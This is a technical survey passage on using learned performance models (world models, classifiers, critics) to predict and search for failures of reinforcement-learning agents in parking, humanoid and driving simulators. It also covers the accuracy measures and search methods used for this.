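DSAGE learns from new runs of a fixed agent instead of a training log. This avoids stale labels, but the tester has to run the agent to get the data. It also doesn't solve the problem of rare failures, because a very reliable agent will hardly ever fail in the new runs. Collecting the data in small batches and retraining after each one helps, because new runs can then correct the model's mistakes. In the maze experiment, this meant about 220 rounds of retraining instead of 6 or 7 for the same number of tested mazes. In Mario, small batches lowered the error in jumps from 10.7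 to 6.5 without the visit stage.

### Predicting the whole run

DREAMTEST uses a world model to restore the order of events. It computes its failure score from the model's predicted runs, which Xu and colleagues call imagined episodes.

DREAMTEST trains on the same kind of log as INDAGO. For each run, it uses the configuration, the final outcome, and the observation, action and reward at every step. INDAGO does not use the step-by-step records. The three logs in the study each contained between about 5,100 and 12,000 runs, including 132 failures for Parking, 836 for Humanoid and 663 for driving.

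The world model is a recurrent state-space model, a type of neural network that carries a summary of the run from one step to the next. Part of this summary is determined by earlier steps and part is random, so the same configuration can lead to different runs. Xu and colleagues made two changes to the standard design. A world model normally starts from recorded observations, but a new test has none, so their model computes the starting state from the configuration. They also feed in the configuration again at every step, so the model still has the shape of the road when the imagined car reaches a bend.

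At each step, five small networks, known as prediction heads, estimate different things from the current summary:

- the next observation;
- the next reward;
- the agent's next action;
- the probability that the run ends at this step;
- the probability that, if it ends here, it ends in failure.

The action head learns to imitate the agent's logged actions, so the model can score a configuration without running the simulator or the agent. The failure head trains only on the last step of each run, because a car that eventually crashes may have been driving well at the start. Labelling those early steps as failures would teach the model to treat good driving as failure.

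During training, the model receives the real observation at each step. When it scores a new configuration, it has to continue from its own predictions, so small errors can build up. To prepare the model for this, training penalises the difference between the state it predicts without the current observation and the state it infers with that observation. For Humanoid and driving, training also makes this comparison for predictions several steps ahead. For Parking, the model did best on the validation data without this longer comparison.

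To turn a predicted run into a single score, DREAMTEST weights each failure prediction by the probability that the run ends at that step:

score = Σₙ *S*(*n* − 1) × *d*(*n*) × *y*(*n*)

Here *d*(*n*) is the predicted probability that a run ends at step *n*, given that it has reached that step, *y*(*n*) is the failure prediction at step *n*, and *S*(*n* − 1) is the probability that the run is still going after step *n* − 1. *S* starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1 − *d*(*n*) at each step.

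Suppose a run lasts at most three steps, with ending probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 and failure predictions of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3. It ends at the first step with probability 0.1, at the second with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and at the third with the remaining 0.45. The score is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 0.56. Taking the highest failure prediction would give 0.9, even though the run has a 55% chance of ending at a different step. Taking the last one would give 0.3 and ignore the high prediction at the second step. Xu and colleagues tried both rules and a plain average, and all three ranked failures less accurately than the weighted score on every task.

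DREAMTEST generates several runs for each configuration and averages their scores. If a predicted run reaches the time limit, DREAMTEST assigns any remaining probability to the last step. The final score again ranks configurations but is not a probability, because Xu and colleagues train the model on a higher proportion of failures than the log contains.

#### How much the predicted runs add

DREAMTEST has richer training data than INDAGO, and that alone might explain better predictions. To test whether generating runs also helps, Xu and colleagues removed that step and predicted failure directly from the trained world model's internal description of the configuration. They measured ranking accuracy on a scale where random ranking scores the failure rate and perfect ranking scores 1. Accuracy fell from 0.39 to 0.18 in driving and from 0.16 to 0.12 in Parking, but barely changed in Humanoid.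 They suggest that the humanoid's starting posture and speed largely determine whether it will fall, whereas a car's failure depends on how it handles each part of the road.

They also cut the predicted runs short. Accuracy was close to random with no predicted steps, and clearly lower with half the usual length than with the full length. This is weaker evidence that long predictions help, because the failure head trains only on final steps, and in shortened runs it scores earlier ones.

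The predicted runs are only roughly right. After 30 steps, their average error was well below that of a forecast that nothing would change. In Humanoid and driving, however, it was only slightly below the error from predicting the average run in the log (0.48 against 0.53 and 0.55 against 0.60, in standardised units). In driving, the predicted car sometimes continues past the point where the real one crashes, which pushes its scores towards zero but can leave their order intact. As with *g* and *h*, predicting the wrong level does little harm if the shape is right.

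The action head may also imitate a driver somewhat worse than the finished agent, because it learns from the whole log, which includes the actions of weaker versions, and the model has no input that identifies the version. As future work, Xu and colleagues propose using the real agent's network to choose the actions. That would remove the mismatch if the predicted observations were accurate enough for the agent to respond to them normally.

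#### Averaging ten models

Two models with the same design and data can score the same configuration differently, because training involves chance. A search makes this worse by picking the configurations with the highest scores, some of which score high only because of that particular model's errors. Averaging the scores of several independently trained models (an ensemble) cancels part of this error, since different models are unlikely to make the same mistake.

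Xu and colleagues train ten world models for each agent. Training one takes about 20 minutes for Parking or Humanoid and an hour for driving, while training INDAGO's classifier takes less than 10 minutes. In their tests, using an ensemble often mattered more than the choice between a world model and a classifier. With the best search method for each, ten INDAGO classifiers found more new failures than a single world model in Parking (11.2 against 10.2 in 50 tests) and Humanoid (17.6 against 12.7), but not in driving. Ten world models found the most in all three tasks.

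### Using the agent's own value estimate

Some agents already contain a performance model. In actor-critic training, the agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the future reward from the current situation. At the start of a run, the current situation is the configuration, so the critic's estimate predicts the return without extra training.

The estimate is useful for testing only if it covers the whole run. Most training methods discount future rewards, multiplying them by a number slightly below 1 for each step of delay. With a multiplier of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away shrinks to about 0.004% of its value, so a crash near the end of a long run would hardly affect the estimate at the start.

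Bontrager and Togelius (2020), in *Learning to Generate Levels From Nothing*, used a critic to judge video game levels. Their agent learned to play a simple dungeon game in which it had to collect a key and reach a door, while a second network generated new levels. They wanted levels that the agent would win about half the time. With a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, such levels have a value of 0, so they trained the generator to produce levels that the critic rated close to 0. Because the critic had to judge a complete game from its first frame, they removed the discount. Removing it makes training harder, because a long detour to the door is then worth as much as the direct route. To compensate, they calculated the value of each situation by averaging over all the actions the agent might take, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the action it took.

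The critic's estimates at the first frame closely followed the rewards the agent went on to earn, but varied much less. Bontrager and Togelius suggest that the estimates may leave out the effect of chance on individual games, which would be harmless, or that they may be accurate only for average levels. The second would be a serious problem for a tester, who is looking for exceptional levels.

The critic also got worse at recognising impossible levels. Some generated levels had no player, key or door, so the game couldn't load them and the agent lost at once. Early in training, when such levels were common, the critic correctly valued them at −1. As the generator improved and they became rare, the critic's estimates drifted upwards. This may be because the later impossible levels were stranger than the early ones, but Bontrager and Togelius think it more likely that the agent had forgotten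 such levels after millions of updates.

Rare failures are a problem for the critic too, because it learns from the agent's recent experience. As the agent improves, the critic gets fewer examples of failure, and its estimates for dangerous configurations may become less reliable. A separate model trained on the stored log keeps the old failures in its data. Harb and colleagues point out that ordinary value functions also learn from many past versions of the agent without any marker of which version produced which data. Older versions can then distort the estimates unpredictably.

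A critic's prediction can also depend only on the input it receives. In the dungeon game, the first frame showed the entire level, but the first image from a car's front camera shows the road only up to the next bend. A critic given only that image would make the same prediction for two roads that differ only after the bend.

### Choosing a design

The right design depends mostly on what data the developer has kept. A log of configurations and outcomes is enough to train a classifier, which is a sensible first choice because it trains quickly and ten of them make a strong ensemble. World models for robots add further difficulties because they may have to predict camera images.

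| Design | Data needed | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor with a version marker (Uesato and colleagues) | Configuration, outcome, stage of training and noise level for each training run | The finished agent fails extremely rarely, and the log covers many versions of it |
| INDAGO classifier (Biagiola and Tonella) | Configuration and pass-or-fail outcome for each training run | The log has at least a few hundred failures after removing the earliest runs |
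| INDAGO regressor (Biagiola and Tonella) | Configuration and a measure of how close each run came to failure | The log has very few failures, and the measure tracks the failures that matter |
| DSAGE two-stage predictor (Bhatt and colleagues) | New runs of the finished agent, with a record of where it went | There is no usable log, runs are cheap, and the outcome depends on where the agent goes more than on timing |
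| DREAMTEST world model (Xu and colleagues) | Configuration, outcome, and every observation, action and reward in the log | The outcome depends on a long interaction, and each real test costs enough to justify the extra training |
| The agent's own value estimate (Bontrager and Togelius) | An agent with a critic trained with little or no discounting | A quick first ranking, when the first observation shows the whole task |

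## Checking the model's predictions before using them

To check a performance model, a tester compares its scores with the agent's actual outcomes on configurations that the model didn't train on. This comparison can easily mislead when failures are rare, because some common accuracy measures then look good even for a nearly useless model. It can also mislead when the outcomes come from a training log, because those often belong to an older version of the agent.

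### Measuring accuracy when failures are rare

Suppose an agent fails on 140 of 10,000 configurations (1.4%) and passes the other 9,860. The tester picks a threshold and treats each of the model's scores above it as an alarm. If half of the failures and a tenth of the passes score above the threshold, the tester gets 70 true alarms and 986 false ones.

The model flags 50% of failures (its recall) and 10% of passes (its false-positive rate). Of its 1,056 alarms, 70 are real failures, a precision of just under 7%.

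The model is still useful for finding failures. Fifty runs on flagged configurations would turn up about 3.3 failures, compared with 0.7 for fifty random runs. But it is of little use for declaring configurations safe. The agent fails on 70 of the 8,944 unflagged ones, or 0.8%, which isn't much better than the 1.4% failure rate across all configurations.

Plain accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is no help here, since a model that always predicts a pass would score higher.

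Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If *b* is the base rate, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be 83% if half of all configurations failed, and 0.5% if one in a thousand did.

Each threshold gives a different recall, precision and false-positive rate, so researchers often summarise the model's performance across all thresholds in one number. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at each threshold. The area under it, AUROC, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen pass. AUROC is 0.5 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking, whatever the base rate.

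AUROC can therefore make a predictor of rare events look better than it is. Even with an AUROC of 0.95, 5% of the passes rank above a failure on average. In the example, that is 493 passing configurations, more than three times the total number of failures.

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. It is roughly the average of the precision values a tester would measure at each failure while working down the ranking. Random ranking gives an AUPRC equal to the base rate (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*), so an AUPRC of 0.12 is poor if 12% of configurations fail and fairly good if 1% do. *Metrics reloaded* (2022) includes an example in which the same predictions have an AUROC of 0.95 but an average precision, a standard estimate of AUPRC, of 0.32.

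It doesn't follow that AUPRC is always the better measure for rare events. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found 424 papers that make this claim, and they argue that it's wrong. Let *t* be the score of a randomly chosen failure, *F*(*t*) the false-positive rate at that threshold, and *A*(*t*) the share of all configurations that score above it. Then

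AUROC = 1 − average of *F*(*t*)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *b*) × average of *F*(*t*)/*A*(*t*)

*A*(*t*) is small near the top of the ranking, so false alarms there reduce AUPRC much more than false alarms further down. AUROC weights all false alarms equally. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when only the top candidates go on to expensive validation, as in drug screening. A tester limited to fifty simulator runs is in the same position. They recommend AUROC when missed cases are the main danger, as they are for a tester who wants to skip everything with a low score.

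AUPRC can also favour the most common kind of failure. In one simulation by McDermott and colleagues, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive cases. They repeatedly made small random changes to the ranking and kept those that gave the highest AUPRC. This improved the ranking within the 5% group but worsened it within the 1% group. A tester who chooses between models by AUPRC could similarly end up with one that ranks hairpins well and gentle bends badly. Measuring accuracy separately for each kind of road would reveal this.

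### Stale labels

All of these measures require correct outcomes to compare the predictions against. The easiest way to get them is to hold out part of the training log, but each logged outcome shows what the agent did at that point in its training, and the finished agent may act differently. To check how much this matters, Xu and colleagues reran the finished agent on about 90% of the configurations in each of their three logs.

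| | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations rerun | 4,547 | 10,658 | 5,162 |
| Recorded as a failure, passed when rerun | 71 | 439 | 227 |
| Recorded as a pass, failed when rerun | 20 | 406 | 291 |
| Share of all labels that changed | 2.0% | 7.9% | 10.0% |
| Failure rate, recorded | 2.6% | 7.0% | 11.5% |
| Failure rate, rerun | 1.4% | 6.6% | 12.8% |

Rerunning the Parking configurations changed only 2% of the labels, but it turned 71 of the roughly 118 logged failures, about 60%, into passes. The overall change was small because nearly all the original labels were passes. The share of failures that became passes was about the same for Humanoid and nearly 40% for driving.

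The log also contains the opposite error, which is easier to overlook. By the same arithmetic, about 30% of the configurations on which the finished Parking agent failed were logged as passes. For Humanoid, the figure was about 57%.

These changes probably don't all have the same cause. In Parking, failures that became passes outnumbered the reverse by more than three to one, as expected from an agent that kept improving. In Humanoid, the two kinds of change were almost equally common. Its simulator can give different results for the same configuration, and Xu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so many of these labels may have changed by chance. They acknowledge that labels from single runs are noisy. Running the finished agent twice on the same configurations would separate the effect of chance from that of training, because training can't cause differences between those runs.

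Old failures are still informative. About 40% of the recorded Parking failures failed again, compared with fewer than 0.5% of the recorded passes.

### How well the best models rank failures

Xu and colleagues compared DREAMTEST, their world model, with five models that take only the configuration as input. These were INDAGO's classifier and regressor, a polynomial in the task parameters, Kriging (which interpolates smoothly between known outcomes) and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which adds up bumps centred on chosen points. They trained each model on ten splits of the log. The table gives the average AUPRC on held-out configurations, scored first against the recorded outcomes and then against the rerun ones.

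| Model | Parking: recorded | Parking: rerun | Humanoid: recorded | Humanoid: rerun | Driving: recorded | Driving: rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking (base rate) | 0.026 | 0.014 | 0.070 | 0.066 | 0.115 | 0.128 |
| DREAMTEST | 0.156 | 0.120 | 0.210 | 0.198 | 0.393 | 0.422 |
| INDAGO classifier | 0.074 | 0.061 | 0.153 | 0.149 | 0.213 | 0.235 |
| INDAGO regressor | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.136 | 0.132 | 0.197 | 0.204 |
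| Polynomial | 0.058 | 0.049 | 0.178 | 0.177 | 0.263 | 0.304 |
| Kriging | 0.058 | 0.048 | 0.152 | 0.148 | 0.242 | 0.247 |
| RBF network | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.170 | 0.167 | 0.239 | 0.236 |

DREAMTEST had the highest average on every task. With rerun labels, it beat the next best model by 97% in Parking, 12% in Humanoid and 39% in driving. Its lead over the polynomial in Humanoid was not statistically significant.

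The best scores are still low. An AUPRC of 0.12 in Parking means a tester working down the ranking would find, on average, about one real failure in every eight configurations. That is far better than the one in 71 expected from random testing, but most alarms are still false. The estimate is also rough. Each Parking test split contained only about 14 failures under the rerun labels, and the standard deviation across the ten splits was 0.063, more than half the score.

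AUROC makes the predictions look much better than AUPRC does. With rerun labels, DREAMTEST's AUROC was 0.82 in Parking, 0.80 in Humanoid and 0.83 in driving. These scores are nearly equal, so they don't show that the model's AUPRC was more than three times as high in driving as in Parking.

The base rate also complicates that comparison. DREAMTEST's AUPRC was about 8.6 times the base rate in Parking, 3.3 times in driving and 3 times in Humanoid, so the model improved most over random testing in Parking, where its AUPRC was lowest.

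When outcomes vary by chance, even a perfect model can't reach an AUPRC of 1. If 13% of configurations made a robot fall half the time and the rest never did, a model that predicted these probabilities exactly would still have a precision of 50% at every level of recall, so its AUPRC would be 0.5. The scores for Humanoid and driving may therefore be closer to the best possible than they look. This explanation is less likely to apply to parking, because Biagiola and Tonella describe only the other two simulators as non-deterministic.

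### What stale labels do to earlier comparisons

Rerunning the agent changed the six models' scores but not their ranking by average AUPRC on any task. This suggests that earlier comparisons based on recorded outcomes may well have identified the best model, but their absolute figures are less trustworthy.

Biagiola and Tonella measured INDAGO's classifiers against recorded outcomes. They reported a precision of 24% and a recall of 17% for Parking, 62% and 48% for Humanoid, and 25% and 12% for driving. They valued precision over recall because reliable guidance matters more for a search than identifying every failure.

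Their log had the same problem. When they replayed recorded Parking failures, an average of 31 failed again. If they replayed 100 at a time, as in their other test sets, more than two-thirds were stale.

The reported precision is probably too high for two other reasons. The test set left out only the first 5% of the log, so it included failures from early in training, when the agent failed far more often. The most precise of the 360 classifiers trained for each task also seems to have been picked using the same test set, which favours lucky results.

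In *XGBoost as a Surrogate Model for Testing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Ramai (2025) remeasured one of INDAGO's pretrained Parking classifiers, also on recorded outcomes, and found a precision of 9.9%. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, reached 44.1%. Ramai notes that the comparison isn't quite fair because XGBoost was tuned much more thoroughly.

The 44.1% precision also wouldn't apply to an agent that fails less often. Ramai's accuracy, precision and recall figures imply that about 5% of the test configurations were failures. Xu and colleagues found a failure rate of 1.4% in their own Parking log. At that rate, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 18%. When Ramai used each model to guide a search and ran the real agent on the results, XGBoost found 17.7 failures in 50 tests and INDAGO's classifier found 15.0, a much smaller gap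 than the one in precision.

Biagiola and Tonella counted failures by running the finished agent, as did *The Pursuit of Diversity*, so stale labels don't affect the counts either paper reports for its searches.

### Configurations unlike the training data

A model may rank familiar configurations well but unfamiliar ones badly. Xu and colleagues built five test sets to check this and ran the finished agent on every configuration in them. The table gives the AUPRC, with the AUROC in brackets.

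| Test set | DREAMTEST | INDAGO classifier | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, goal slots not seen in training | 0.067 (0.63) | 0.039 (0.43) | 0.047 (0.59) |
| Parking, starting positions beyond the usual range | 0.203 (0.81) | 0.066 (0.58) | 0.083 (0.67) |
| Humanoid, 20% with the most unusual torso height | 0.298 (0.78) | 0.221 (0.67) | 0.231 (0.69) |
| Humanoid, 5% with the most unusual torso height | 0.327 (0.77) | 0.230 (0.64) | 0.303 (0.69) |
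| Driving, 20% of roads with the most total curvature | 0.475 (0.75) | 0.299 (0.60) | 0.329 (0.63) |

DREAMTEST again had the highest AUPRC on every set, but its AUROC was lower on all five than on ordinary configurations. In driving, its AUPRC rose from 0.422 to 0.475 while its AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.75. AUPRC probably rose because the agent fails more often on sharply curved roads, which raises AUPRC even if the model ranks those roads less well. Xu and colleagues don't report the base rates of failure in these sets, so we can't tell exactly how much the models improved on random testing.

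Every model did badly on the unseen parking slots. INDAGO's classifier was worse than chance, as it tended to score failures below passes. The RBF network came closest to DREAMTEST, with an AUPRC of 0.058, and its AUROC of 0.64 was slightly higher than DREAMTEST's. INDAGO's regressor ranked almost at random (AUROC 0.51) and had an AUPRC of 0.045, so the base rate of failures was probably around 4%. If so, DREAMTEST's AUPRC was only about one and a half times what random ranking would give.

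The Humanoid and driving sets are an easier test. Xu and colleagues selected the Humanoid configurations from an ordinary random pool and the driving ones by ranking roads by curvature, so the logs probably contain some similar examples. The unseen slots are more like what a tester faces when an agent moves to a new site, and the model was barely worth using on them.

### A checking procedure

The results above suggest the following checks before a tester relies on a model.

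1. Draw a fresh random sample from the ordinary distribution and run the finished agent on it. Don't add extra failures to the sample. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) warns that if the share of failures differs from the real one, AUPRC will change and may even put the models in a different order. If outcomes vary by chance, run part of the sample twice.
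2. Report AUPRC next to the base rate, with AUROC as a second measure. Also report precision among the top-ranked configurations, using as many as the budget allows for validation. If that precision is no higher than the base rate, random testing would do just as well.
3. Sort the sample into bands by score and compare the average score in each band with the share of runs that failed. This checks calibration, which means whether a score of 0.1 really corresponds to a 10% chance of failure.
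4. Repeat the measurements on a set that differs from the training data in the way that deployment is likely to differ, and report that set's own base rate.
5. Train a simple polynomial on the same data. In Humanoid, it did nearly as well as DREAMTEST. If the larger model isn't clearly better, use the polynomial.

Calibration needs its own check because AUPRC and AUROC depend only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave both unchanged. Neither DREAMTEST's scores nor INDAGO's are probabilities, but if a failure weighs *k* times as much as a pass in training, a tester can convert a classifier's score *s* back with

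*p* = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

When *k* is about 40, as in INDAGO's driving log, a score of 0.8 becomes a probability of about 9%. The formula corrects only for the weighting, so the probabilities will still be wrong if the labels are stale. Comparing them with the share of failures in each band will show how far off they are.

The main drawback of the procedure is the number of runs it needs. At a base rate of 1.4%, it takes more than 2,000 random runs to collect 30 failures, over forty times the 50 validation runs that Xu and colleagues allowed for each search. With 30 failures, a measured recall of 50% is still uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way.

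A tester who can't do this can still measure precision at the top of the ranking from the validation runs, without any extra runs. Recall can't be measured from them because they leave out the configurations that the model scored as safe. Running the agent on even a few hundred random low-scoring configurations would expose a model that often misses failures, though not one that rarely does.

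## Searching for failures with the model

Even with a fast model, a tester can't score every possible test, so they need a search method to decide which configurations to score and which of those to run.

### Ranking a random pool

Uesato and colleagues used the simplest method in 2018. They drew a pool of random configurations from the ordinary distribution, scored them all, and ran the agent on the one with the highest score. They repeated this with new pools until the agent failed. Each pool had 1,000 configurations for the driving task and 10,000 for the humanoid task.

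Testing only the highest-scoring configuration of all would be better if the model were perfect. But Uesato and colleagues point out that the highest score may be hard to find, and that a high score from a learned model doesn't guarantee that the agent often fails there. Suppose the model mistakenly gives one harmless road a score of 0.99 and gives every dangerous road 0.9 or less. A tester who runs only the top road will see the car pass every time. With fresh pools, that road rarely comes up, and each mistake by the model wastes only one run.

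In the median case, this method needed 198 times fewer runs than random testing to find a driving failure, and 3,100 times fewer to find a humanoid fall. The expected time to the first failure dropped from 2.7 hours to 1.1 minutes for driving, and from 77 hours to 6 minutes for the humanoid. Training the model took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. Including that time, the search was 27 times faster than random testing for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

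Finding a failure took fewer runs with larger pools. The median was 5 runs for driving and 33 for the humanoid. With pools a tenth of the size, the medians rose to 23 and 173, and with pools ten times larger they fell to 3 and 11.

The humanoid needed such large pools because it fell in only one in 110,000 random runs. At that rate, running all 10,000 configurations in a pool would produce about 0.09 falls on average, so even a perfect model that picked one configuration per pool couldn't make the humanoid fall in more than about 9% of runs. With the learned model, it fell in about 3%.

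Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the configurations that had made the agent fail in training, starting with the most recent. Replay needs no model and was often much faster than random testing. However, an agent can learn to handle those configurations and still have other failures that replay never finds, as one of the five humanoids did. In driving, the few training tracks that could come up in testing caused no failures, so replay didn't help.

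### Hill climbing with the model's gradient

Ranking depends on random draws to produce good candidates, and they do this better for some tasks than for others. Biagiola and Tonella point out that Parking has few validity rules, so a tester can quickly draw a large pool. A random list of road commands often breaks the rules for roads, so it's more efficient to alter a road that already obeys them. The humanoid's starting posture and speed consist of 47 continuous numbers, and random draws rarely come close to the worst combinations.

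INDAGO therefore builds tests by changing existing ones. Its hill climber works as follows:

1. Start with a random configuration or one that made the agent fail in training.
2. Make several altered copies, keeping only valid changes.
3. Score the original and the copies, and keep whichever has the highest predicted risk.
4. Repeat from there until time runs out, then run the agent on the result.

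Each test had a time limit of 5 seconds for Parking and Humanoid and 30 seconds for driving. In that time, the hill climber only made predictions and didn't run the agent.

INDAGO can choose the changes at random or use the model's gradient. The gradient measures how much the predicted risk would rise or fall if each parameter changed slightly. INDAGO picks the parameter with the largest effect and changes it in the direction that raises the risk. For example, if the heading has the largest effect in a Parking configuration and a higher value is riskier, INDAGO increases the heading. The size of the change is random, and the gradient is only accurate for small changes, so the new configuration may have a lower score, which step 3 checks for.

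Biagiola and Tonella give an example of why old failures are useful starting points. Suppose an agent once failed to park next to an occupied slot but has since learned to do it. It may still be bad at that manoeuvre, and turning the car to face the opposite way at the start could make it fail again.

### A genetic algorithm

A hill climber improves one configuration at a time and can get stuck when no single change raises the score. INDAGO's genetic algorithm improves a population of configurations. In each generation, it carries the highest-scoring ones over unchanged. To fill the remaining places, it picks pairs of high scorers as parents, copies them, sometimes swaps parts between the copies, and then alters the copies. The best of the parents and copies go into the next generation.

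The algorithm swaps parts of two roads by cutting both lists of commands at the same point and exchanging the ends. This can join a difficult start from one road to a difficult finish from another, which a hill climber would have to build one change at a time. The swap can also produce an invalid road, so INDAGO retries it several times.

The algorithm also replaces the lowest-scoring configurations with new random ones or with failures from the training log, to keep the population from becoming too uniform. When time is up, the tester runs the agent on the highest-scoring configuration.

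Biagiola and Tonella generated 100 tests with each method and repeated this ten times. The table shows the average number of failures. All the hill climbing and genetic searches in the table used the gradient.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking random pools | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing from random configurations | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Genetic algorithm from random configurations | 8 | 1 | 5 |
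| Hill climbing from training failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Genetic algorithm from training failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |
| Replaying training failures | 31 | 1 | 13 |

They report that hill climbing from training failures found about 50% more failures than ranking. Much of this lead seems to have come from the starting points, because the table shows that neither search beat ranking in Parking or driving when it started from random configurations. Replay, which uses no model, found the most failures in Parking and slightly more than hill climbing in driving.

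These counts don't measure how many of the failures were discoveries, because a search that starts from a recorded failure and returns it nearly unchanged counts the same as one that finds a new weakness.

### Counting only new failures

Xu and colleagues dealt with this by counting only novel failures. A generated test counts if the agent fails on it and the log doesn't already record a failure on the same configuration, so replaying logged failures scores zero. They treat two configurations as the same if every number in them matches to four decimal places.

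Each method had 50 validation runs, and every experiment was repeated ten times. The ranking method scored a pool of 3,000 configurations and ran the top 50. The genetic algorithm and the hill climber started from recorded failures and could make up to 5,000 predictions for each test they proposed.

The table gives the average number of novel failures for INDAGO's classifier and for DREAMTEST, the world model. The first row shows how many failures 50 random runs would find if the agent failed as often as it did on the rerun log. The second row shows the number that random testing actually found.

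| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing, expected from the rerun log | 0.7 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| Random testing, measured | 0.5 | 4 or fewer | fewer than 1 |
| INDAGO classifier, ranking | 2.0 | 11.6 | 4.2 |
| INDAGO classifier, genetic algorithm | 5.4 | 9.4 | 0.4 |
| INDAGO classifier, hill climbing | 4.8 | 10.8 | 5.7 |
| DREAMTEST, ranking | 4.6 | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| DREAMTEST, genetic algorithm | 9.7 | 8.9 | 5.6 |
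| DREAMTEST, hill climbing | 10.2 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Ten DREAMTEST models, ranking | 6.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Ten DREAMTEST models, genetic algorithm | 10.1 | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| Ten DREAMTEST models, hill climbing | 14.5 | 19.9 | 4.7 |

Ten DREAMTEST models gave the best result on each task. They found 29% more novel failures than the best older combination in Parking, 22% more in Humanoid and 79% more in driving, though the Humanoid difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). They found more than twenty times as many failures as random testing would in Parking and about six times as many in Humanoid. The advantage was smaller in Humanoid mainly because random testing already finds several failures there.

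#### Did the older models beat random testing in driving?

The two random-testing figures for driving differ by a factor of about nine or more. When Xu and colleagues reran the logged roads, the agent failed on 12.8% of them. At that rate, 50 random roads should have produced about six failures, but Xu and colleagues found fewer than one. They don't explain the difference.

The logged roads were probably harder than the ones the generator produces for testing. Biagiola and Tonella also found a failure rate of only about 1% on random roads, though with a different training run. In DREAMTEST, the agent failed on 24% of the 50 roads that ten models ranked highest out of 3,000 new ones. On the logged roads, even a single model had an AUPRC, a measure of average precision, of 0.42. Precision at the top of a ranking is normally higher than the average, so a precision of only 24% in the top 50 suggests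 that the new pool contained fewer dangerous roads.

The choice of figure for random testing matters because the older models found so few failures. With ranking, single models found between 3.8 and 6.3, and the best ensemble of ten found 6.8. If random testing found 6.4, there would be no point in using the older models. By the measured figure, they found at least five times as many failures as random testing. The measured figure is the fairer comparison if the ranked pool came from the same generator, as it seems to have. The older models therefore probably did beat random testing, except for INDAGO's classifier combined with the genetic algorithm, which found only 0.4.

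A base rate taken from a training log may not apply to newly generated tests, even if the finished agent reruns the logged tests. This is a good reason to include random runs in any comparison of search methods.

#### Did INDAGO's lead over ranking survive?

INDAGO kept a clear lead only in Parking, where both of its searches found more than twice as many novel failures as ranking with the same classifier. In Humanoid, ranking did slightly better than either search. In driving, hill climbing was slightly ahead of ranking, but by less than the typical variation between repetitions. The genetic algorithm now found 0.4 failures and ranking found 4.2, compared with 42 and 5 in the original study.

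The new counting rule may not explain all of this change. The two studies also used different training logs, and Biagiola and Tonella took the highest-ranked configuration from a new pool for each test, while Xu and colleagues took the top 50 from one pool.

### Why searches return failures already on record

A search that starts from recorded failures begins close to the highest scores it can find, because the model learned from those same failures. If no valid change raises the score, the starting configuration is the best one.

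The clearest case is in driving, where ten DREAMTEST models were combined with the genetic algorithm. On average, 36.8 of the 50 tests made the agent fail, but 33.0 of those were exact copies of recorded failures and only 3.8 were new. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model was accurate enough to keep the search close to the dangerous road it started from, where small changes kept producing the same crash. A less accurate model can send the search elsewhere by mistake. With the same algorithm, ten INDAGO regressors found 6.7 novel failures, although the regressor was the least accurate of the six models at ranking driving failures.

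The validity rules for roads make this worse. Some recorded failures barely satisfy the rules, so most changes to those roads make them invalid. The hill climber kept failing to construct a valid neighbour and took 30 to 40 hours to propose and run 50 driving tests, while ranking took about half an hour to do the same.

Testers could avoid much of the waste by comparing each proposed test with the log before running it, since the comparison doesn't require the test's result. Xu and colleagues could then have used the 33 repeated runs to test other roads. Instead, they removed the repeats after running them, and they list a search that accounts for novelty as future work.

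Each repeat confirms that the finished agent still has an old weakness, but a tester can learn this without any search by replaying the log.

Ranking avoids the problem because its candidates are new random draws. It also needs no gradient and no recorded failures to start from, so it's a sensible method to try first. But in parking, with ten DREAMTEST models, hill climbing found more than twice as many novel failures as ranking, so a tester shouldn't always stop at ranking.

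### Counting different kinds of failure

The four-decimal rule can count a failure as novel even when it is almost the same as an old one. If a search makes one bend a hundredth of a degree sharper, the rule treats the result as a new road. It also counts two nearly identical new failures separately.

Biagiola and Tonella therefore grouped failures by what the agent did. For each failed run, they recorded the car's path or the humanoid's height over time. They then used k-means clustering to divide the runs into *k* groups of similar runs. In one kind of Parking failure, the agent ran out of time before getting the car into the slot at the right angle. In another, it hit the car in the next slot. The humanoid sometimes fell within about 70 steps, and sometimes stumbled, recovered and fell much later.

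They report two measures of diversity. Coverage is the share of groups in which a method found at least one failure. Entropy shows how evenly the failures are spread across the groups. If *p*ᵢ is the share of a method's failures in group *i*, then

entropy = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ / log₂ *k*

The result is 1 when every group contains the same number of failures and 0 when all the failures are in one group. For example, if ten failures are split nine and one between two groups, the entropy is 0.47.

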